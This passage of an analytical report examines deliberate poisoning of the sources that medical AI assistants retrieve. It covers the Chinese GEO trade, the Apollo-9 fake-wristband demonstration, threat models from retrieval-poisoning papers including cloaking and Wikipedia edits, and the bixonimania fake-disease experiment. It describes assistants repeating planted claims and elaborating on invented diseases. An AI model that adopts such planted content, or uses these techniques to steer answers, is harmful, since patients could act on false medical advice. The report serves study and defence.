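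That last figure depends on some strange choices. The more reliable group includes private medical practices, specialised clinics and online pharmacies, so a link to a stem cell clinic, which Snyder's team would see as a conflict of interest, could have improved Google's score. SE Ranking also sorted sites by the type of organisation behind them and didn't check whether individual pages were accurate. The company sells tools for tracking a brand's visibility in AI answers, and its article recommends them.

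The counts themselves are more useful, although Deda gets one comparison wrong. She writes that Google cited YouTube 3.5 times as often as netdoktor.de, a large consumer health site, but the ratio of her totals (20,621 and 7,519) is 2.7.

YouTube's lead in the AI Overviews matters for poisoning because anyone can upload a video. YouTube was far more prominent there than in the ordinary results for the same searches, where it ranked 11th with 5,464 appearances. Of the 25 videos that Google cited most often, 24 came from hospitals, clinics, health organisations and similar channels. But those 25 made up less than 1% of all the YouTube links, and SE Ranking didn't examine the rest.

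### The Apollo-9 wristband

Chinese state television's annual March 15 programme exposes businesses that cheat consumers. In 2026, a segment on GEO gave the clearest public demonstration so far of someone deliberately planting health-related content. 环球网's *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒*, which reproduces the broadcaster's text, describes how an industry insider invented a smart wristband called the Apollo-9 and got AI systems to recommend it.

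The insider bought a GEO program on a shopping site and entered the details of his imaginary product, the Apollo-9, including "quantum entanglement sensing" and "black-hole-level" battery life. The program wrote more than ten promotional articles with made-up user feedback and ratings, and published two of them through social media accounts he had set up in advance. Two hours later, he asked an AI model about the Apollo-9. The model's answer, which relied on a single article, praised the product's health monitoring, repeated its absurd specifications and described it as suitable for older users and people interested in wellness.

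This first test was easy to pass, because the Apollo-9 was a complete data void.

His second test was harder because the Apollo-9 had to compete with real wristbands that people had been reviewing for years. Over three days, he published 11 articles disguised as eight expert reviews, two industry rankings and one user review. He then asked AI models to recommend smart health wristbands, without naming the Apollo-9. Two of them recommended it near the top of their lists.

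English-language reports sometimes combine the two tests. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, says two models recommended the product within hours of more than a dozen articles going online. The broadcaster's text gives hours for the first test and three days for the second. Cheng adds that the wristband supposedly measured blood glucose without piercing the skin. This is the most dangerous of the false claims, because someone with diabetes might trust a real device advertised in the same way.

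The segment's text doesn't name the models, say how many others failed to recommend the wristband, or report whether asking again gave the same results. It shows that the attack can work, but not how often. ByteDance responded that such systems had not affected its chatbot Doubao. Alibaba said that similar technologies didn't affect the core reasoning of its Qwen model. That is a weak defence, because a model can reason correctly from a false article and still recommend a wristband that doesn't exist.

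The day after the broadcast, a video maker on the Chinese site Bilibili successfully repeated the trick with another invented product. Assistants did start to identify the Apollo-9 as a fabrication, probably because news reports about the hoax now far outnumbered the articles promoting it. Those reports filled the data void around the Apollo-9, but other data voids remained open.

### The trade behind it

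The insider used an ordinary commercial product. The China Media Project, a research group, cites a report by the news site Sixth Tone that sellers openly offer GEO services on Taobao and JD.com. A three-month subscription costs 3,600 to 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). 宋 and 王 write that a brand can buy a place in an answer for 2,000 yuan (about $290), and that disreputable firms pay as little as a dozen or so yuan for each low-quality article.

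One firm told state television that it had served more than 200 clients in a year and could get a product into the top three on any platform. This is a sales pitch that nobody seems to have tested. The head of the company behind the insider's software used the word "poison" himself when discussing the business, and said that every company likes the service but hopes its competitors won't use it. His firm could also smear a rival for a fee.

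Accounts of the GEO trade repeatedly mention health products. According to World Internet Conference (2026), the broadcast exposed organisations that had invented expert credentials and product reviews while shoppers were asking chatbots to compare blood pressure monitors. 北京青年报 reports that marketers presented a non-existent expert as a doctor at a top-tier hospital. Wang told the newspaper that sellers of health products and physiotherapy devices are among the more eager buyers of GEO because their profit margins are high and their industry standards are still immature.

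### What regulators did next

Cheng notes that China had no specific rules on GEO at the time of the broadcast. *Regulating AI Marketing in China*, a post from the international network of advertising lawyers GALA, described the programme as a signal that regulators were paying attention. The China Advertising Association and platforms such as the social network Xiaohongshu soon began work on standards and enforcement, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation and Content Manipulation Spark Regulatory Crackdown in China* (2026).

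MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026) reported in May that China's national internet regulator had added data poisoning to a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. In a warning carried in 环球网's *污染数据、操控榜单 你信任的AI可能已被“投毒”!*, the Ministry of State Security described people using GEO tools to flood platforms with false reviews, and named medicine among the fields that tampering with AI models could threaten.

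The China Media Project is wary of this campaign. It accepts that consumers could be harmed, but argues that officials describe "AI poisoning" in the same terms they already used for ideological threats, which helps them justify tighter control of information in general.

The campaign doesn't seem to have stopped the trade. In June, 北京青年报 found that the business had never gone away and that the exposure had made more people aware of it. Firms that once promised to influence AI answers now sold "source management" or more accurate "brand cognition". The first penalty to attract much notice came in October, when Shenzhen's market regulator fined a small GEO firm 50,000 yuan (about $7,200) for inventing rankings in bulk, as reported in IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The fine isn't much of a deterrent, since GEO firms charge about the same amount each quarter to shape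 what chatbots tell investors about a listed company, according to Caixin Global.

Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs new laws. Zhao Binghao, a professor quoted by Caixin Global, says existing advertising and competition law doesn't clearly cover AI-generated content, and he wants faster legislation and higher penalties. 陈 and 朱 think existing law covers the worst cases. If a firm invents a rating, a regulator can punish it for false advertising without showing that any AI system cited the rating or that any customer believed it.

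Proof is much harder when each statement is defensible and only the overall picture misleads, as in a lot of health marketing. A regulator would find it harder still to show that a campaign changed an assistant's answers. The same question can produce different answers on different days, so the two scholars say that one bad answer isn't enough and suggest repeated tests over time, along with records of what the firm published and where. They add that deleting the original article may not end the problem, because other sites may have copied it. They want stricter checks on sources in medicine, law and finance.

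Some developers have acted on their own. Caixin Global reports that Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao has several layers of filtering and that Alibaba's Qwen has an experimental fact-checking feature.

Fines for invented rankings wouldn't apply to an ABA clinic that writes a page about stem cells, and it is hard to see why they should if the page is accurate. The clinic got its page into chatbots' answers by publishing something relevant on the open web, much as the insider with the wristband did. Someone who wanted to spread a dangerous falsehood about a medicine could use the same method.

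## Who would poison a medical assistant, and what would they need?

Marketers already publish health content to influence AI answers, and a few researchers and journalists have done it to prove a point. Other people have reasons to try. Each one's choice of channel would depend partly on what they want, what they can spend and how much they mind getting caught.

### Four sources of false texts

The most likely attacker is someone selling a treatment. One sale of an expensive therapy would pay for a cheap GEO subscription, and Simon Fraser University's stem cell study found that sellers' pages already get into answers. But the text has to name the product, so an investigator knows whom to suspect. The connection is less obvious if someone else publishes the text. NZ Skeptics' *Fragment 176–191* (2026) reproduces a January 2026 email offering the group's website a "science-backed" article about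 a beauty supplement. The NZ Skeptics writer suspects that people who send such emails hope to influence AI summaries, but this is a guess, and they may only want links that improve their Google ranking.

An ideological campaigner wants to spread a belief they usually hold themselves, for instance that vaccines are dangerous. Campaigners tend to have little money, but exposure hardly matters to those who already say the same things publicly under their own names. Blomfield, in *Don't fall for Russia's lies about key vaccines and Mpox's origin*, describes a doctor telling a conference that the HPV vaccine causes infertility and that new malaria vaccines were designed to shrink Africa's population. Both claims are false. This is evidence that the motive exists, but the doctor was speaking to people in a room, so it isn't evidence that campaigners have targeted AI assistants.

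State influence operations have the biggest budgets and the least to fear from exposure. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a private Russian firm. The firm's "Project 2026" was a plan to shape how people and chatbots understand political issues through Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks. The US, the UK and the EU had all sanctioned the firm for supporting Kremlin-directed disinformation, but this doesn't seem to have deterred it. An entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *Russian Disinformation Campaign Targets AI Systems via Fake Websites* (2026), attributes thousands of fake sites to the project. Forbidden Stories found that another Russian campaign paid up to $10,000 for a single article.

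Those operations were political. Russia has also spread health disinformation in Africa, and a State Department official quoted in ADF Magazine (2024), which the US military's Africa Command publishes, warned that it might lead people to skip vaccines. There doesn't seem to be a documented state operation against medical assistants, though a state could also work through campaigners. A researcher whom Blomfield quotes says the Kremlin tries to spread health disinformation through evangelical groups, but Blomfield adds that there is no evidence the Kremlin was paying the doctor at the conference.

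Careless and fraudulent authors are trying to get published, not to attack assistants, so their papers don't count as poisoning. But they probably put more unreliable papers into scholarly indexes than deliberate attackers do. Fraudsters have good reason to make their papers dull and plausible, because exposure could end their careers. The withdrawn ivermectin preprint may have been fraudulent, while the paper in *Cureus* that cited the bixonimania preprints seems to have been merely careless.

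### What the attacker can do and know

Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker can do, knows and wants. Threat models for retrieval poisoning vary so much that success rates from two papers often can't be compared. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of AI systems that search the web and calls for every result to be reported with the attacker's access and knowledge.

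Access varies the most. An attacker who can only publish depends on an index picking up the document and a retriever ranking it highly. Someone who can edit a shared page, such as a Wikipedia article or a forum thread, benefits from the page's existing ranking. WARP, an attack that Luo and colleagues describe, changes only about 13 words on such a page. Edits like these can also be bought. beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) quotes an investigation which found that partners at a London PR firm had ordered paid-for changes to Wikipedia. An attacker who can write to the database can put text straight into the assistant's corpus without using the web.

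*PoisonedRAG* assumes that last kind of access and several planted texts per question. *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses the same threat model, and in its example the poisoned system answers "syphilis" instead of AIDS. *ToxicRAG* (2026) needs only one text per question, but the attacker still adds it to the corpus, and the paper leaves open whether any real product would allow this. *DisarmRAG* (2025) assumes a more powerful attacker, who alters the retriever itself and offers the altered version for download so that a developer might install it.

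*TriShieldRAG* (2026) treats anyone who can edit a shared wiki or upload a file as having write access. That is fair for a hospital whose assistant searches an internal wiki. But if the assistant searches PubMed or Google, an attacker has to publish a document and then separately get it into the index.

Attackers also differ in whether they know the questions, the retriever or the language model. A "white-box" attacker can inspect the retriever and adjust a text until it scores well. A "black-box" attacker can't, but may be stronger than the term suggests. The one in *ToxicRAG*, for example, knows the exact questions and can add documents to the corpus. The attacker in *Confundo* (2026) is closer to an ordinary web publisher, because it can't inspect or query the system and can only prepare documents for it to collect, although the questions are still fixed in advance.

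It is more reasonable to assume that attackers know the questions in medicine than in most fields, because patients ask predictable things. Anyone could guess that parents will ask whether stem cells help with autism. But the assistant rewrites the question before searching, so the attacker usually knows the topic and can only guess at the search query.

Most of these attacks have a narrow target. *RefineRAG* (2026) aims for one plausible wrong answer to one question and explicitly excludes general degradation. The attack in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which deals with systems that retrieve medical images along with text, is broader. The attacker doesn't know what users ask and tries to get poisoned entries into as many results as possible, but still needs a way to add entries to the knowledge base and a sample of similar data.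 A seller would more likely target all questions about one product. Degrading an assistant in general would mainly suit someone who wanted the public to stop trusting it.

Stealth means hiding the falsehood, the author or both. The table compares the three low-barrier channels with *PoisonedRAG* on all four points.

| | Preprint server | Predatory journal | Health website | *PoisonedRAG* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
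| Access | Publish, after brief screening | Publish, for a fee | Publish, and edit own pages later | Write to the database |
| Knowledge | Topic | Topic | Topic | Exact questions, sometimes the retriever |
| Likely target | A narrow research question | A claim that other papers may cite | A product or treatment | Chosen questions |
| Stealth | Looks like research, but leaves a permanent record | Looks peer-reviewed, but many indexes leave it out | Easy to change or delete | No outsider needs to see the text |

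A website owner can also use cloaking, which means showing an assistant's crawler one text and human visitors another. A reader who checked the citation would find nothing wrong. Luo and colleagues found no study of cloaking among the 34 they reviewed.

All three channels give an attacker publish-only access. In security, this is the "weakest" assumption because it assumes the attacker can do the least. It is also the most realistic one for assistants that search the web or scholarly indexes, because almost anyone can put up a web page. A supplement seller can't write to OpenEvidence's database, so an attack that requires this may be useless to them. An attack that works from a web page would also work for someone with more access.

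Luo and colleagues class 23 of the 34 studies (67.6%) as publish-only. In 15 of those 23, the researchers put the planted page into a simulated or offline corpus themselves, so they didn't find out whether a real search engine would have picked it up. None of the 34 tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product, which could have misled real users. The Apollo-9 broadcast is the closest to such a test.

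### From publication to harm

For a planted document to hurt a patient, someone has to publish it, an index has to include it, and a retriever has to select it for the patient's question. The model then has to adopt its claim in the answer, and the patient has to act on that answer. If each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, the chance of harm per question is their product:

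P(harm) = p(published) × p(indexed) × p(retrieved) × p(adopted) × p(acted on)

Attackers could plant a page saying that a supplement can replace metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes, or one falsely saying that a newly launched herbal extract is safe for the liver. All the numbers below are invented.

| Step | Type 2 diabetes | New herbal extract |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 0.9 | 0.9 |
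| Indexed | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Retrieved | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Adopted in the answer | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Acted on | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| All five | 0.000036 | 0.019 |

For diabetes, the attacker's main obstacle is getting the page retrieved, because it competes with thousands of better ones. Raising its chance of retrieval from 0.01 to 0.1 would multiply the expected harm by ten, while making publication certain would increase it by only 11%.

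Little has been written about the extract, so the assistant will almost certainly retrieve the planted text and is unlikely to reject it. The patient acting on the advice is now the least likely step, so most of the remaining protection is the patient's own caution.

On these numbers, a question about the extract is 540 times as likely to harm the person asking as one about diabetes, but far fewer people would ask it. With a million questions about diabetes and a thousand about the extract, the expected number of people harmed is 36 for diabetes and about 19 for the extract. A seller can raise the number for the extract by advertising, because more customers then ask whether the product is safe.

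The early probabilities depend on the channel. medRxiv's screeners might reject a paper. A predatory journal would almost certainly publish it, but the chance of indexing might be closer to 0.28, the share of predatory dermatology articles that were found in Google Scholar.

Laboratory attack success rates usually measure only whether the assistant retrieves the poisoned text and adopts it in its answer. When researchers write the text into the database themselves, publication and indexing are certain, and no patient acts on the answer. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time in that setting would therefore have a much lower than 90% chance of causing harm.

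How often people act on false advice is probably the hardest number to estimate. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) says many studies show that people who see false claims about untested treatments often start those treatments and stop effective ones. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the man replaced his table salt with sodium bromide for three months. His bromide level reached 1,700 milligrams per litre, where the normal range ends at 7.3. People would surely follow advice to take a harmless-sounding supplement at a very different rate from advice to stop taking insulin.

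### Does deliberate attack matter more than ordinary error?

Sceptics can point out that assistants give many bad answers without an attacker. HealthDay (2026) reports that 19.6% of the chatbots' answers in the *BMJ Open* audit were "highly problematic". Ordinary users probably see a lower rate, since BMJ Group says the researchers designed the prompts to push the models towards misinformation. The bromide case can also be explained without an attacker.

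There is more evidence on political disinformation, and much of it supports the sceptics. In early 2025, the monitoring company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots and found that they repeated Kremlin falsehoods 33% of the time (Nukta, *Russian disinformation 'infects' AI chatbots, researchers warn*). NewsGuard blamed the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Kremlin websites, for flooding the web with material that AI systems would pick up. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, then ran a small test and found false claims in only 5% of answers and links to disinformation sites tied to the Kremlin in 8%. They thought the chatbots mostly used these sites where credible information was missing.

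A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, November 2026), collected 18,263 answers from four assistants during Latvia's parliamentary election. Of the answers in Russian, 34.6% cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 4.0% of those in Latvian. But the covert Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations, and most of the rest went to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly. The rate didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources.

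But averages hide the topics an attacker would pick. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) looked at topics with little or no mainstream coverage. On these topics, Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or aligned sites in about 70% of the 128 answers counted for each. The think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models for claims by one Russian front organisation. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), about one in six answers supported the claims, another 31% used them without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them.

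These rates range from 5% to 70% largely because the researchers asked about different things. Data voids can't fully explain these results, since the hostile sources in the Latvian study appeared most often on well-documented topics. It is also unclear how well the findings apply to medicine, where there is far more authoritative material than there is on most political rumours.

The sceptics are probably right that model errors and ordinary marketing produce far more bad health advice today than deliberate poisoning does. But an attacker chooses the topic and the false answer, whereas a model's errors aren't designed to benefit anyone. Errors may also become rarer as models improve. When Illingworth put the bromide question to four chatbots in October 2026, none repeated the mistake. Poisoning could be harder to eliminate, because even an excellent model can't fill a data void, although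 it might notice one and warn the user.

### Why nobody can count the cases

Neither side has a count of injured patients to support its view. DeVerna and colleagues, who include the misinformation researcher Filippo Menczer, argue that harm from AI health answers is largely invisible to the institutions meant to prevent it. A doctor's advice goes into the patient's chart, a harmful drug leads to side-effect reports, and a misleading advertisement stays where a regulator can see it, but a chatbot's answer leaves no record outside the company that runs the chatbot. Companies don't give researchers a way to collect these conversations, and users have no public body to report a bad answer to.

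Many users wouldn't know they had anything to report. DeVerna and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that wrongly reassures someone about their symptoms. If a doctor diagnoses the illness months later, the patient may never connect the delay with that conversation.

Their paper is an argument without new data, but its basic point is hard to dispute. They propose that users get a legal right to their own health conversations with AI systems, that someone collect and investigate reports of harm as regulators do for drugs, and that independent researchers get access to the systems in use. They don't trust companies to report on themselves, because a company would then decide what counts as harm.

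Public lists of AI incidents don't fill the gap. OECD's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail, Enabling Spread of Health Disinformation* (2025) counts as an incident a study in which researchers deliberately made chatbots give false health answers. The study is a useful warning about what the systems can do, but we can't learn from it how many patients received such answers.

Even a saved conversation might not be enough to identify poisoning. An investigator would also need the original text of the passages the assistant retrieved, because the owner of a web page can change it the next day. The investigator would then have to find out who wrote the page and why.

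## What happened when researchers invented a disease and published it?

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and published texts about it. AI assistants were soon describing it as real. Chris Stokel-Walker covered the case in a *Nature* news report in April 2026, and it has become a standard example of AI systems accepting fake research papers as genuine. But her motive and most of the dates are public, and the dates show that the papers can't have caused the assistants' first answers.

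### How the team built the disease

Osmanovic Thunström got the idea from teaching. In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said that she lectures on where language models get their data, and that few of her students, most of them in medicine and psychology, knew. She wanted an example she could follow from a passing mention to an established disease.

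She started from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Anything in the archive could reappear in a model's answers unless someone filtered it out, so she set out to write something that looked credible at a glance. She invented a researcher, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, and a university, Asteria Horizon University in the nonexistent Nova City, California, because she believed that AI systems give both a lot of weight. She also put the word "bixonimania" on other sites so that it would seem to come from several places.

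The team published two posts on the blogging site Medium and two preprints, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which summarises Nature's report. The preprints went to Preprints.org. The first, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), describes software that recognises the disease from pictures of pink eyelids with 92% accuracy. Its invented authors put the disease's prevalence at about one person in 90,000. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a randomised trial in which people sat near a blue lamp for up to 12 hours a day. After four weeks, their eyelids had supposedly darkened by 15%, compared with less than 2% in the control group.

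Osmanovic Thunström says the team consulted physicians and patients to make the experiment as harmless as possible. The disease they chose is mild, and the treatment in the first preprint is glasses that filter blue light.

She thought some filter, probably a human one, would keep the preprints out, and that a couple of blog posts were too few to matter. She says the assistants picked up both the preprints and the blog posts.

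### The signs of fakery

The team left readers many clues that the disease was invented. "Mania" is a psychiatric term, so no eye doctor would use it to name a condition of the eyelids. The lead author's name means roughly "the Lying Loser". The first preprint thanks a professor at the Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory on the USS Enterprise, and both preprints credit the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation "for its work in advanced trickery". The first also calls its own accuracy an impressive feat "as this entire paper is made up". The second describes its participants as "made-up" three times.

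The fakery isn't disclosed in either abstract, so a reader who stopped there would have missed nearly all of this. An assistant that retrieved only the abstract or a short passage might have seen just as little. The plainest hint outside the body of either paper is the phrase "an RCT with an r-BS design" in the second paper's title. Osmanovic Thunström meant "r-BS" as "real BS".

The abstracts contain errors that a specialist should catch. Both define blue light as 500–700 nanometres, a range that runs from green to red. The second reports a stronger effect in people with Fitzpatrick skin types Q and Z. Dermatologists use the Fitzpatrick scale to grade how skin reacts to the sun, and it only has types I to VI. The same abstract divides 50 participants between two groups, while a table further down lists 50 in each.

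Even an attentive reader could have missed the hoax. Its odd names are weaker evidence than they seem afterwards, because real science has plenty of strange names too. In Gavi's *The fake disease that fooled the internet*, Jonathan Goodman and Mariam Rashid, social scientists at the University of Cambridge, describe a public festival event at which four speakers presented their work and the audience voted on who was lying. The two liars, an actor playing a climate researcher and a real researcher who had falsified her results, got the fewest votes. One of the honest speakers worked in galactic archaeology, a real branch of astronomy, and an audience member wrote that the name was too cool to exist. This was one event with only four speakers, so it doesn't prove much.

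### The answers came before the preprints

The earliest dated chatbot answers in Nature's report are from 13 April 2024, when Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive exposure to blue light. That month, OpenAI's ChatGPT was also telling users whether their symptoms matched the disease. The order of events can be worked out from the server's record for the first preprint, Izgubljenovic, Tippet and colleagues (2024).

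| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-March | The blog posts appear on Medium |
| 13 April | Copilot and Gemini describe bixonimania |
| 15 April | Preprints.org receives the first preprint |
| 25 April | Preprints.org approves it |
| 26 April | The first preprint goes online |
| 4 May | The team submits the second preprint |
| 6 May | The second preprint goes online |

On 13 April, the team had not yet submitted the first preprint. If a planted text caused those two answers, it must have been a blog post or one of the scattered mentions elsewhere. Like pages on health websites, these are low-barrier sources that no screener had to approve, whereas the preprints had to pass at least some moderation. The first preprint spent ten days at a server that usually takes about one day, and the reason for the delay is not recorded.

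Like the Apollo-9 wristband, bixonimania was a complete data void, and a blog post was enough to fill it. Even if every assistant had refused to read preprints in April 2024, Copilot and Gemini could still have given the same answers. People who retell this as a story about preprints therefore have the emphasis wrong, at least for the first month.

The dates also make it less likely that the models learned from the blog posts in training. Google would have had only about four weeks to train a version of Gemini on them and release it, and Copilot was built to answer from Bing's search results. Osmanovic Thunström set out to show how training data shapes a model, but if the posts influenced the first answers, they probably did so through live search.

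Later answers are harder to trace to a source. The newsletter aicentral's *Bixonimania* reports that the AI search service Perplexity also presented the disease as real within months. Scientific American and Smithsonian magazine both report that chatbots were still suggesting it in 2025. By then, all the planted texts had been online for months, so a search could have found any of them, and newer models could have learned from them in training. The preprints may well have contributed to these later answers.

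Invented details can sometimes identify an assistant's source. The figure of one in 90,000 has no basis outside the planted texts, so an assistant that repeats it is almost certainly drawing on them, directly or through someone who copied them. The phrase "relatively rare" is weaker evidence because it could describe thousands of diseases.

### Retrieval or invention?

Another possibility is that the chatbots made up their first answers without drawing on any source. Chatbots often go along with whatever a user mentions, and a model that has never seen the word "bixonimania" may still write a fluent paragraph about it. Smithsonian magazine notes that some of the answers came from prompts that named bixonimania.

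Omar and colleagues measured this tendency in a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*. They wrote 300 patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a blood test, a physical sign or a disease that doesn't exist. After physicians checked the cases, the team gave them to six language models and counted how often each model elaborated on the invented detail as if it were real. The rate ranged from 50% to 82% across the models. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%. Nobody had planted the invented details online, so the models had no false article to retrieve.

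The study differs from the bixonimania case in that Omar's team placed each invented detail among realistic ones, and a model may be less likely to treat an unfamiliar disease as real when someone asks about it directly. But the models were of roughly the same generation as the assistants that answered in 2024, and the rates are high enough that Copilot could have made the same remark about any made-up word, so the remark on its own is poor evidence of retrieval.

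Gemini's answer is better evidence because it gives the right cause, blue light. Someone guessing from the name alone would probably suggest a psychiatric disorder. However, some prompts asked about eyelid colour and blue light, and if the prompt behind this answer mentioned blue light, Gemini could have repeated it.

The most convincing answers are those in which the user described symptoms and the assistant supplied the name "bixonimania". A model can't guess that word, so it must have come from training data, a search result or earlier in the conversation. Smithsonian magazine confirms that some answers came from questions that mentioned eyelid colour and blue light but not the name.

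Osmanovic Thunström's account shows how much prompting it could take to get a chatbot to mention bixonimania. When she described red or pink eyelids, the chatbot first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. After she ruled those out, it asked about screens. She said she used them a lot and was thinking about buying blue-light glasses, and it suggested other kinds of hyperpigmentation before bixonimania. The exchange is good evidence that the planted texts had reached the chatbot. It also suggests that a patient with sore eyes would usually have heard about several real conditions first.

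Nobody outside the team can tell how often any of this happened. A research paper would normally report the number of prompts, their exact wording and the share of answers that mentioned bixonimania, but the team doesn't seem to have published one. The piece in *Nature* was journalism, although a speaker biography, POINT's *Almira Osmanović Thunström*, refers to "a landmark Nature study". *Quo Vadis?* (2026), a paper on AI in scientific discovery, also cites Stokel-Walker's report when it discusses the case.

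The story has picked up errors because there is no paper to check it against. According to aicentral, a viral thread in May 2026 claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The 40 million figure is OpenAI's estimate of how many people ask ChatGPT about health each day.

### A test that could tell them apart

The experiment lacked a control condition. The simplest one would be a set of invented diseases that the researchers never publish. They could make up 20 names in the same style, choose ten at random to write about online, keep the other ten to themselves, and ask the assistants about all 20 in the same words. The difference gives the effect of publishing:

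effect = share of answers treating published names as real − share treating unpublished names as real

Suppose the assistants treated the published diseases as real in 80% of answers and the unpublished ones in 66%, the average in Omar's study. Publication would then account for only 14 percentage points of the 80%. The researchers would need about 150 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size, and somewhat more in practice because repeated answers about the same name tend to be similar. Testing several names would be better than testing one because some invented words sound more medical than others.

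Asking the questions before publishing anything would also help. If Gemini had already linked bixonimania to blue light on 1 March, the blog posts couldn't have been the reason.

Neither control shows whether an assistant retrieved the details or learned them in training. To find out, the researchers would have to ask every question twice, once with web search on and once with it off. If an assistant describes a published disease correctly only when it can search, it probably retrieved the details. If it still gets them right with search off, it probably learned them in training. Its answers about the unpublished names show how often it would have made something up anyway.

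The control is even easier for questions about symptoms. The assistants can't name an invented disease that was never published, except by coincidence, so almost any mention of a published one is evidence that the planted text reached them. A full record of Osmanovic Thunström's symptom prompts would therefore be more useful than another dozen quotations about how intriguing bixonimania is.

It is too late to run these tests on bixonimania itself, because a Wikipedia page describes the disease as fake and several assistants began giving corrected answers after Nature's report.

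### The citation in *Cureus*

Human researchers also cited the hoax. On 27 November 2024, the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* by Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024), three dermatologists at a medical school in Mullana, India. They examined 250 patients with dark circles under the eyes. In discussing screen use, they describe bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure" and say that research on the mechanism is under way. They cite the second preprint.

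The preprint probably appealed to them because it described a trial that seemed to explain a difference among their own patients. Those with severe dark circles averaged 6.6 hours of screen time a day, while those with mild ones averaged 3.1 hours. But the preprint only calls for further research and doesn't report any under way.

Osmanovic Thunström thinks that researchers cite papers like hers because they let AI tools collect references and don't read them. *Quo Vadis?* states as fact that human researchers spread the disease by relying on AI output. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have shown that it happened here. The dermatologists could have made this mistake without AI. The preprint's title contains both "blue light" and "periorbital hyperpigmentation", so an ordinary search could have found it, and the abstract contains everything they repeated about the disease.

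The paper cites a review of the concept of stress as its source for a sign of thyroid disease, darkened skin around the eyes. This seems an odd source and is another hint of carelessness.

AI has made bad references more common. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) followed an audit by the same team that flagged thousands of apparently fabricated references in open-access papers in PubMed Central. In one paper on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. But a search for fabricated references would have missed the bixonimania preprint, because it existed at the address the dermatologists gave.

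Ernst (2026), in *cureus is a very strange journal*, relays reports by Retraction Watch that *Cureus* had retracted about 125 papers since Springer Nature bought it in late 2022, and that Clarivate had dropped it from Web of Science over concerns about quality. But PubMed Central holds a copy of the dermatologists' paper, so an assistant that excluded preprints and blogs could still have found bixonimania there, in a peer-reviewed article.

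Osmanovic Thunström believes this made matters worse, because the models now had a peer-reviewed source for the disease. She could be right, but to show it she would need the models' answers to the same questions from before and after November 2024.

*Cureus* retracted the paper on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. According to aicentral, the journal acted after *Nature* contacted it. Retraction was harsh, since the measurements of those 250 people didn't depend on bixonimania and a correction could have removed the sentence. But the paper cited a trial of "made-up" people, which gives an editor good reason to wonder whether the authors had read their other sources either.

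Medical jokes could enter the literature before chatbots arrived. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* describes a case report about a man with his heart in his abdomen, which the journal *Medicine* published and later retracted. The authors had plagiarised it from a roughly ten-year-old April Fools' joke. In that case an author knew the report was fake, whereas the dermatologists seem to have believed the preprint.

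### Was it right to publish a fake disease?

Preprints.org withdrew the second preprint (Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep, 2024) on 10 April 2026, three days after Nature's report, citing "fabricated and non-authentic content that does not represent valid scientific research" in its notice. The first preprint came down as well. By then, both had been online for nearly two years.

The day before the withdrawal, Reuther (2026), in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers*, fairly questioned whether the papers should have stayed up that long. The argument for an experiment like this is that it involves real search engines, which many laboratory tests leave out. Osmanovic Thunström did this with a mild disease and an openly ridiculous author. She also argues that others may be using the same method maliciously, and the public is better off knowing that it works.

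Although bixonimania was presented as mild, false claims about it could still have caused harm. The first preprint claims that doctors often mistake it for conjunctivitis, and that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing the right glasses. If a chatbot had repeated these claims to someone with conjunctivitis, an infection that is sometimes contagious, that person might have bought glasses instead of seeing a doctor. There is no report of this happening. The AI-written entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease*, calls the harm "clear" but doesn't identify anyone who suffered it.

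The experiment most clearly affected the three dermatologists, who lost a publication. They bear much of the blame, but they also hadn't agreed to be subjects of an experiment. Psychology researchers who deceive participants are normally expected to justify it to an ethics board beforehand and to tell the participants afterwards. It is much harder to tell everyone who might have read a preprint or a chatbot's answer.

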